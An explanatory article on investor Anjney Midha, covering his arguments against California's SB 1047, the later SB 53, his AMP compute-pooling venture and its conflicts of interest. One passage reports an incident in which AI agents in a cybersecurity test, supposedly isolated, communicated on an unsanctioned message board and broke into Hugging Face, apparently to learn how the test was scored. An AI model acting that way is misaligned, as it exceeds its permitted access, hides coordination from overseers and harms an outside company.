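His argument did fit the version that the Senate passed. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that this version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. That rule would have covered the startup's efficient model. Wiener removed the rule and added the $100 million cost condition when the bill moved to the Assembly. When the interviewer asked Midha about that condition, he replied that it had "the same fundamental flaws".

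Cheaper compute is a better reason to expect a fixed number of operations to cover more developers over time, but the bill's cost condition accounts for falling prices. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. If the price halved, a startup could perform that many for $50 million and remain exempt, and the bill would not cover a developer until it used about 2 × 10^26. Regulators could have changed the compute figure after 2027, but not the cost figure. Understanding AI thought the condition might even make the bill ineffective, if companies never needed to spend $100 million on training a leading model.

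Midha also agreed with the interviewer that an Apple G4 computer from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's terms. That comparison is mistaken, because SB 1047 set its threshold by total operations rather than speed. A G4 did around a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the threshold of 10^26. Older US export rules did restrict computers by their speed, so the G4 is a fair example of how those limits went out of date.

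He had a stronger point when he asked whether training costs would include salaries, data, failed runs, or the cost of a model the developer had adapted. Understanding AI describes the amended test as counting only the value of the training compute, which answers some of this but leaves questions about earlier runs. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* adds that operations are hard to measure, and that a company can get more from a model by using compute when people use it instead of during training. The article still calls the version with the cost condition "much more reasonable".

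### Wiener's replies

Wiener answered a16z and the startup programme Y Combinator on 1 July 2024 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He objected to a line about "civil and in some cases criminal liability", which the interviewer says in the Midha transcript. Midha then warned that founders would not risk "jail time or financial ruin". Wiener replied that the criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie under oath, and that a developer who made an honest mistake about a model would not go to prison. Midha had also said that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly cause harm, but the bill asked only for reasonable assurance.

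Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. A company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it gave up its Californian customers. Midha's warning about founders leaving for friendlier states implied that moving would be enough to escape the bill.

His reply on open source was weaker. He said that the shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's possession, and that the bill gave open-source developers a seat on the board overseeing its regulator. This addressed the "kill switch" but not the problem of modified models. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with an attack, and Understanding AI thought a developer might have to give assurances about versions that other people had changed, in which case the safest course would be not to publish the weights.

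None of the models Meta had released by then would have qualified. Its largest, Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. But a successor easily could have, and many startups build on such models because they can't afford to train their own. So the bill could have hurt startups it did not cover, which was a better argument against it than Midha's claim about the threshold. Supporters could reply, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz did, that a model whose maker can't give the assurance should not be published. Whether one agrees depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

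a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's answer to Wiener on 2 August, still maintained that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

Midha had money at stake. He sat on the board of Mistral, which published open-weight models and would have been subject to the bill if it trained a large enough one, and a16z invested in Black Forest Labs during the debate. His stake in Anthropic complicates this, because he said the bill would favour large companies with armies of lawyers, and Anthropic was becoming one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thought in June that such a law was premature. Midha's investments are a reason to check his claims carefully, but other people without his holdings reached similar conclusions about open models.

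Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Midha had also wanted the bill to fail, but his argument about the threshold was almost the opposite of Newsom's.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

California passed a milder law the next year, also by Wiener. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It relies mainly on disclosure, and doesn't require developers to build in a way to shut a model down or give assurances about versions that other people have modified.

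SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million training-cost threshold. Cheaper compute could therefore bring more small companies under its lighter duties, as Midha had feared with SB 1047, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Events have given less support to his view of AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

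This was far less serious than the threat of weapons of mass destruction that Midha had dismissed, and his prediction about those still stands. But he had also described AI models as "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases, and the agents attacked an outside company without a malicious user telling them to. Nobody could be punished under a law that covers only misuse. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If "zero liability at the model layer" covered a developer's own tests, it would rule out such a case. Midha was mainly objecting to liability for what customers do, so he might accept an exception for those tests.

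He had already softened his tone by April 2026, three months before the attack. According to Podcast Digest, he told 20VC that "AI alignment is hard, but not the hardest problem". He was treating alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a real problem rather than science fiction, but he thought that getting people to agree was more pressing. He does not seem to have publicly withdrawn his position on liability.

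In the same interview he proposed an "iron dome for inference". Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Western companies would route requests to their best models through a shared system that could detect attempts to copy the models, especially from China. The system could protect only models that stay on their developers' servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Midha had urged in 2024, anyone can run the model without using the system.

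## AMP and the pooling of computing power, from October 2025

In October 2025, Midha told a16z's staff that AMP would "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams", according to The Information. The name comes from the ampere, the unit of electric current. Midha had already pooled GPUs for a16z's startups through Oxygen, and AMP, a separate company, was to do the same for universities and other organisations as well.

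Andreessen Horowitz invested in AMP, and in June 2026 it still listed Midha as a venture partner with seven board seats. It is unclear exactly when he stopped being a general partner. The latest account of his posts is from October 2026, when Murawczyk introduced him as AMP's founder and a visiting scientist in Stanford's applied physics department. He was also teaching a computer science course there and spending three days a week at Periodic Labs, the materials company. Murawczyk mentioned Andreessen Horowitz only as a past job, so Midha may have given up the venture partnership since June, or Murawczyk may have left it out.

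### How the pool works

A lab that rents GPUs usually signs a long lease and pays for the chips whether or not it uses them. Its demand is uneven because researchers try ideas on a few chips, then want as many as they can get when one works. If the lab leases enough for these peaks, many of the chips sit idle the rest of the time. AMP puts the idle share at independent labs at 30 to 40 percent, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*.

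Suppose two labs each need 1,000 GPUs one week and 200 the next. On its own, each lab leases 1,000 and uses 60 percent of them on average. If their busy weeks alternate, a shared pool could serve both with 1,200 GPUs instead of 2,000. If their busy weeks coincide, that pool is 800 GPUs short in those weeks.

AMP leases computing capacity from companies that own data centres and GPUs, and owns none itself. It guarantees each member lab a minimum amount, which Midha calls "base load", and members can draw more at short notice. They pay in "grid credits", and AMP's software assigns each job to chips from Nvidia, AMD or another maker. Inference jobs can fill the gaps between training runs.

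The design follows one at Google, where Midha's co-founder and former Stanford roommate worked on Borg, the scheduling software. Google's research teams had guaranteed capacity and could bid credits for more, and jobs with higher bids could interrupt those with lower bids. The host of Latent Space pointed out that critics blame a credit market inside Google for the company's failure to build GPT first, saying nobody could commit enough of its computing power to one large, risky project.

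Companies AMP has invested in get compute at cost, and AMP sells any surplus at "a modest profit", Midha told Sources. He has also set aside a couple of thousand H100 chips for university labs and other non-profits. A separate arm, Foundry, invests in AI labs and helps start new ones. Members can contribute data or models as well as money, according to *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In the same report, Liam Fedus, chief executive of Periodic Labs, said the main value was collective bargaining, since data centre operators take a large group of buyers more seriously than a single startup.

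### The electricity grid

Midha calls AMP an "independent system operator" and compares it to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC. PJM forecasts demand, tells power stations how much to generate and runs the market where they sell electricity, but it owns no power stations or transmission lines. Midha said that before such grids, factories kept their own generators and ran them at half capacity.

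That is a good description of the waste, but GPU-hours are much harder to share than electricity. A large training run needs thousands of chips wired closely together, so 50 idle chips in each of 100 data centres can't replace 5,000 in one building. Code written for Nvidia's chips may run slowly on AMD's, or need rewriting first. A lab also has to copy its data to wherever the chips are. Software can hide some of these problems from the researcher, but it can't remove the physical distance between chips.

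AI labs' computing needs also differ less from one another than the power needs of businesses in a town. In Midha's example, a steel factory needs extra power at night and a shoe mill needs it during the day. AI labs often want more chips at the same time, for instance when a rival's breakthrough leads them all to pursue the same idea. Midha had expected AMP to have spare capacity by the end of 2026, but told Latent Space in June that all of that capacity had gone in the previous six weeks.

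### What pooling saves

In 2026 the rental price of a B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, reached $4.89 an hour, roughly double the January price, according to Leodex's *AMP PBC Raises $1.3B for GPU Utility Grid to Democratize AI Compute*. A lab that uses 60 percent of the hours it pays for therefore pays $4.89 ÷ 0.60, or $8.15, for each useful hour. Midha says that AMP can raise that share to about 95 percent. This would cut the cost by 37 percent, to $5.15, if AMP adds no charge of its own and the 95 percent figure is right.

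Midha has claimed a far larger saving. In Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* (2026), he said that labs renting at an advertised $2.50 an hour effectively pay $25 to $28, and that AMP brings the effective price back to $2.50. He blamed idle chips, but at 60 percent use the effective price would be only $4.17. A price of $25 to $28 would mean that only 9 or 10 percent of the computing power a lab pays for does useful work.

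He probably reached that range by also counting waste inside the chips. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that goes into running the model. A chip in constant use can still have a low MFU if it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In the same interview, Midha said that xAI's Colossus II data centre had an MFU below 11 percent. Dividing $2.50 by 9 or 10 percent gives almost exactly his range.

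If he calculated it that way, pooling cannot deliver most of the saving. Sharing chips fills idle hours, but raising MFU takes better networking and more efficient code. At a lease price of $2.50 an hour, a lab with an MFU of 10 percent would still pay $25 for each hour's worth of full-speed computing, even if its chips were never idle. No lab reaches 100 percent. Midha puts the best labs at 60 to 70 percent, which means they would pay about $4.

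AMP's members may have saved more from buying early than from sharing. AMP began securing its 2026 capacity in January, and Midha said in June that it could resell that capacity for twice the price. A member paying the January price and using 95 percent of its capacity would pay about $2.57 per useful hour, compared with $8.15 for a lab that leased later and used 60 percent. This advantage lasts only as long as the contracts, and if prices fell, AMP would be overpaying. It limits that risk with call options, which let it rent capacity later at a price fixed in advance. If the market price drops, AMP can let the option lapse and lose only the fee.

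### Money, contracts and chips

The Information reported that Midha had been trying to raise more than $10 billion. By May 2026 AMP had raised more than $1.3 billion from a16z, the startup programme Y Combinator and several cloud companies. In September, HedgeCo's *Anjney Midha’s Amp Committed About $1.3 Billion for AI Ventures* (2026) described the $1.3 billion as committed and cautioned against calling it a completed fund. Investors in a venture fund usually promise a sum and pay it in stages, so AMP may not have received all the money. Midha told Sources that the venture arm alone had "billions of dollars" in commitments, a larger sum than these reports support.

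At $4.89 an hour per chip, $1.3 billion would rent about 30,000 B200s for a year, with nothing left to invest in labs. AMP's targets are far larger. A gigawatt can power roughly half a million current AI chips and their cooling. AllMind's *Compute Market is Broken* puts the target at 1.3 gigawatts over four years, with about $40 billion of equity, debt and other financing. PulseAugur's *Amp raises $1.3B for AI compute grid*, an AI-written summary, puts it at 1.9 gigawatts over five years. These average 325 and 380 megawatts a year, so they could be versions of the same plan.

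AMP had not contracted for all of this by June. Midha told Latent Space that "we only have 1.2 gigawatts", but then said that AMP had not secured all of it. He called it the amount of demand AMP had "started to secure", so it is unclear how much was under contract. He also estimated that members would need about six gigawatts for their bursts over the next four years.

AMP had much less computing power running than its four-year target. In May, Midha said that thousands of chips were running through AMP and that several hundred megawatts would come online by the end of the year. If "thousands" meant 5,000 to 10,000, the chips would have drawn 10 to 20 megawatts, or around 1 percent of the target. There is no public confirmation yet that the several hundred megawatts have come online.

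New data centres also need local support. Midha had heard that local opposition threatened up to 20 percent of those planned in the US for 2026, though he thought the number might be overstated. He liked a proposal from Scott Nolan, founder of the nuclear fuel company General Matter, to raise the price of compute from $4 to $4.50 an hour and give the difference to residents in cash. A 100-megawatt site with 50,000 chips in constant use would pay residents about $219 million a year, enough to win over many towns. The 12.5 percent price increase would offset about a fifth of the savings from pooling.

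AMP's known members all have ties to Midha, so their membership is a weaker endorsement than it seems. The New York Times named Periodic Labs and ElevenLabs, and PulseAugur adds Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Midha sits on the boards of three of these companies and invested his own money in the fourth, ElevenLabs. To even out demand, AMP needs many more members, including some he has no stake in.

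### Periodic Labs and CS153

Periodic Labs is the clearest example of how Midha wants AMP to work with a company. He helped start it in 2025 with Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led physics research at Google DeepMind. AMP invests in it and supplies it with compute.

Periodic is looking for a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. Periodic's models propose new materials, robots make them, and the company trains the models further on the results. Midha argues that AI improves fastest where something outside the model can check its answers, as software tests do for code. At Periodic, physical experiments provide that check.

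X-ray diffraction shows how a material's atoms are arranged, and so whether the robots made the intended material. He told Odd Lots that it shows whether the material has the properties the model predicted, but finding out whether it superconducts takes separate electrical and magnetic tests. The feedback is real but slower than in programming, where a test may take seconds. Midha said in June that a room-temperature superconductor was only a few years away, but in October the company was still looking for one.

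His next planned company would predict how long terminally ill patients have to live. He worked on this as a graduate student under Nigam Shah, a Stanford medical professor, training simple neural networks on patient records. He believes a precise estimate would let patients avoid useless treatment and spend more of their last weeks at home. He told Latent Space that the technology worked, but that doctors feared malpractice suits over wrong predictions and the law offered no way to shift that responsibility to the AI system. This is hard to reconcile with the "zero liability at the model layer" he demanded in 2024, which would leave doctors liable for a model's mistakes.

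Midha teaches CS153, Frontier Systems, at Stanford. The course covers how to build AI systems, from land and power for data centres to training the models. For the final project, each student creates a model as a "one-person frontier lab". The course became known as "AI Coachella", after the music festival, because its speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Ben Horowitz of a16z. Midha puts the lectures online for free. He says he teaches the course because leaders who don't understand AI will trust it with the wrong tasks. Teaching also brings him into regular contact with AMP's suppliers and investors, and with students who might start the next labs.

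### Hoarding, conflicts of interest and control

"The world's wealthiest and most powerful companies are hoarding the infrastructure for themselves," Midha told The New York Times. The same article names Anthropic among the few companies with the money and connections to get enough computing power. Yet AMP's fund put "a few hundred million dollars" into Anthropic in early 2026, he told Latent Space. That amount is probably the $300 million in the title of his 20VC interview.

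At a valuation of $380 billion, $300 million would buy less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic, so the investment gives AMP little influence there. Midha estimates that about 80 cents of every dollar a lab spends on research and development goes to a chip supplier such as Nvidia. By that estimate, much of AMP's money could go toward chips that its smaller members also need. Midha hasn't answered this objection directly, but he defends Anthropic as an example of efficiency, saying that its staff of fewer than 5,000 produces better models than Google's much larger one.

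The conflict of interest with smaller labs is more serious. AMP invests in some of its customers and sells to them at cost, while others pay a markup. When chips are short, it has a financial reason to supply the companies it has invested in first. It may also learn when a lab is preparing a big training run, which would be useful information for a competitor in its portfolio. The comparison with PJM is weakest here, because federal rules bar a grid operator like PJM from having a financial interest in the companies that use its market, and AMP has no such restriction.

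Midha told Odd Lots that AMP doesn't own labs, though it does own shares in some. He also said that as a director he gets excited when companies switch from long leases to AMP's grid. He sits on the boards of companies that have to decide whether to buy from AMP. A director in that position would normally leave the decision to the rest of the board, but there is no public record of whether Midha did.

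AMP could also become a gatekeeper itself, since it decides who may join and how members compete for scarce chips. Midha answers that it should become an open protocol that anyone could use to buy or sell capacity. In June, though, it was open mainly to a group of labs, universities and "trusted parties".

He also points to AMP's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. He says this lets AMP settle for a modest profit. This safeguard is limited because under Delaware law, which most American startups choose, only shareholders can sue to enforce that commitment, so a lab that AMP turned away could not.
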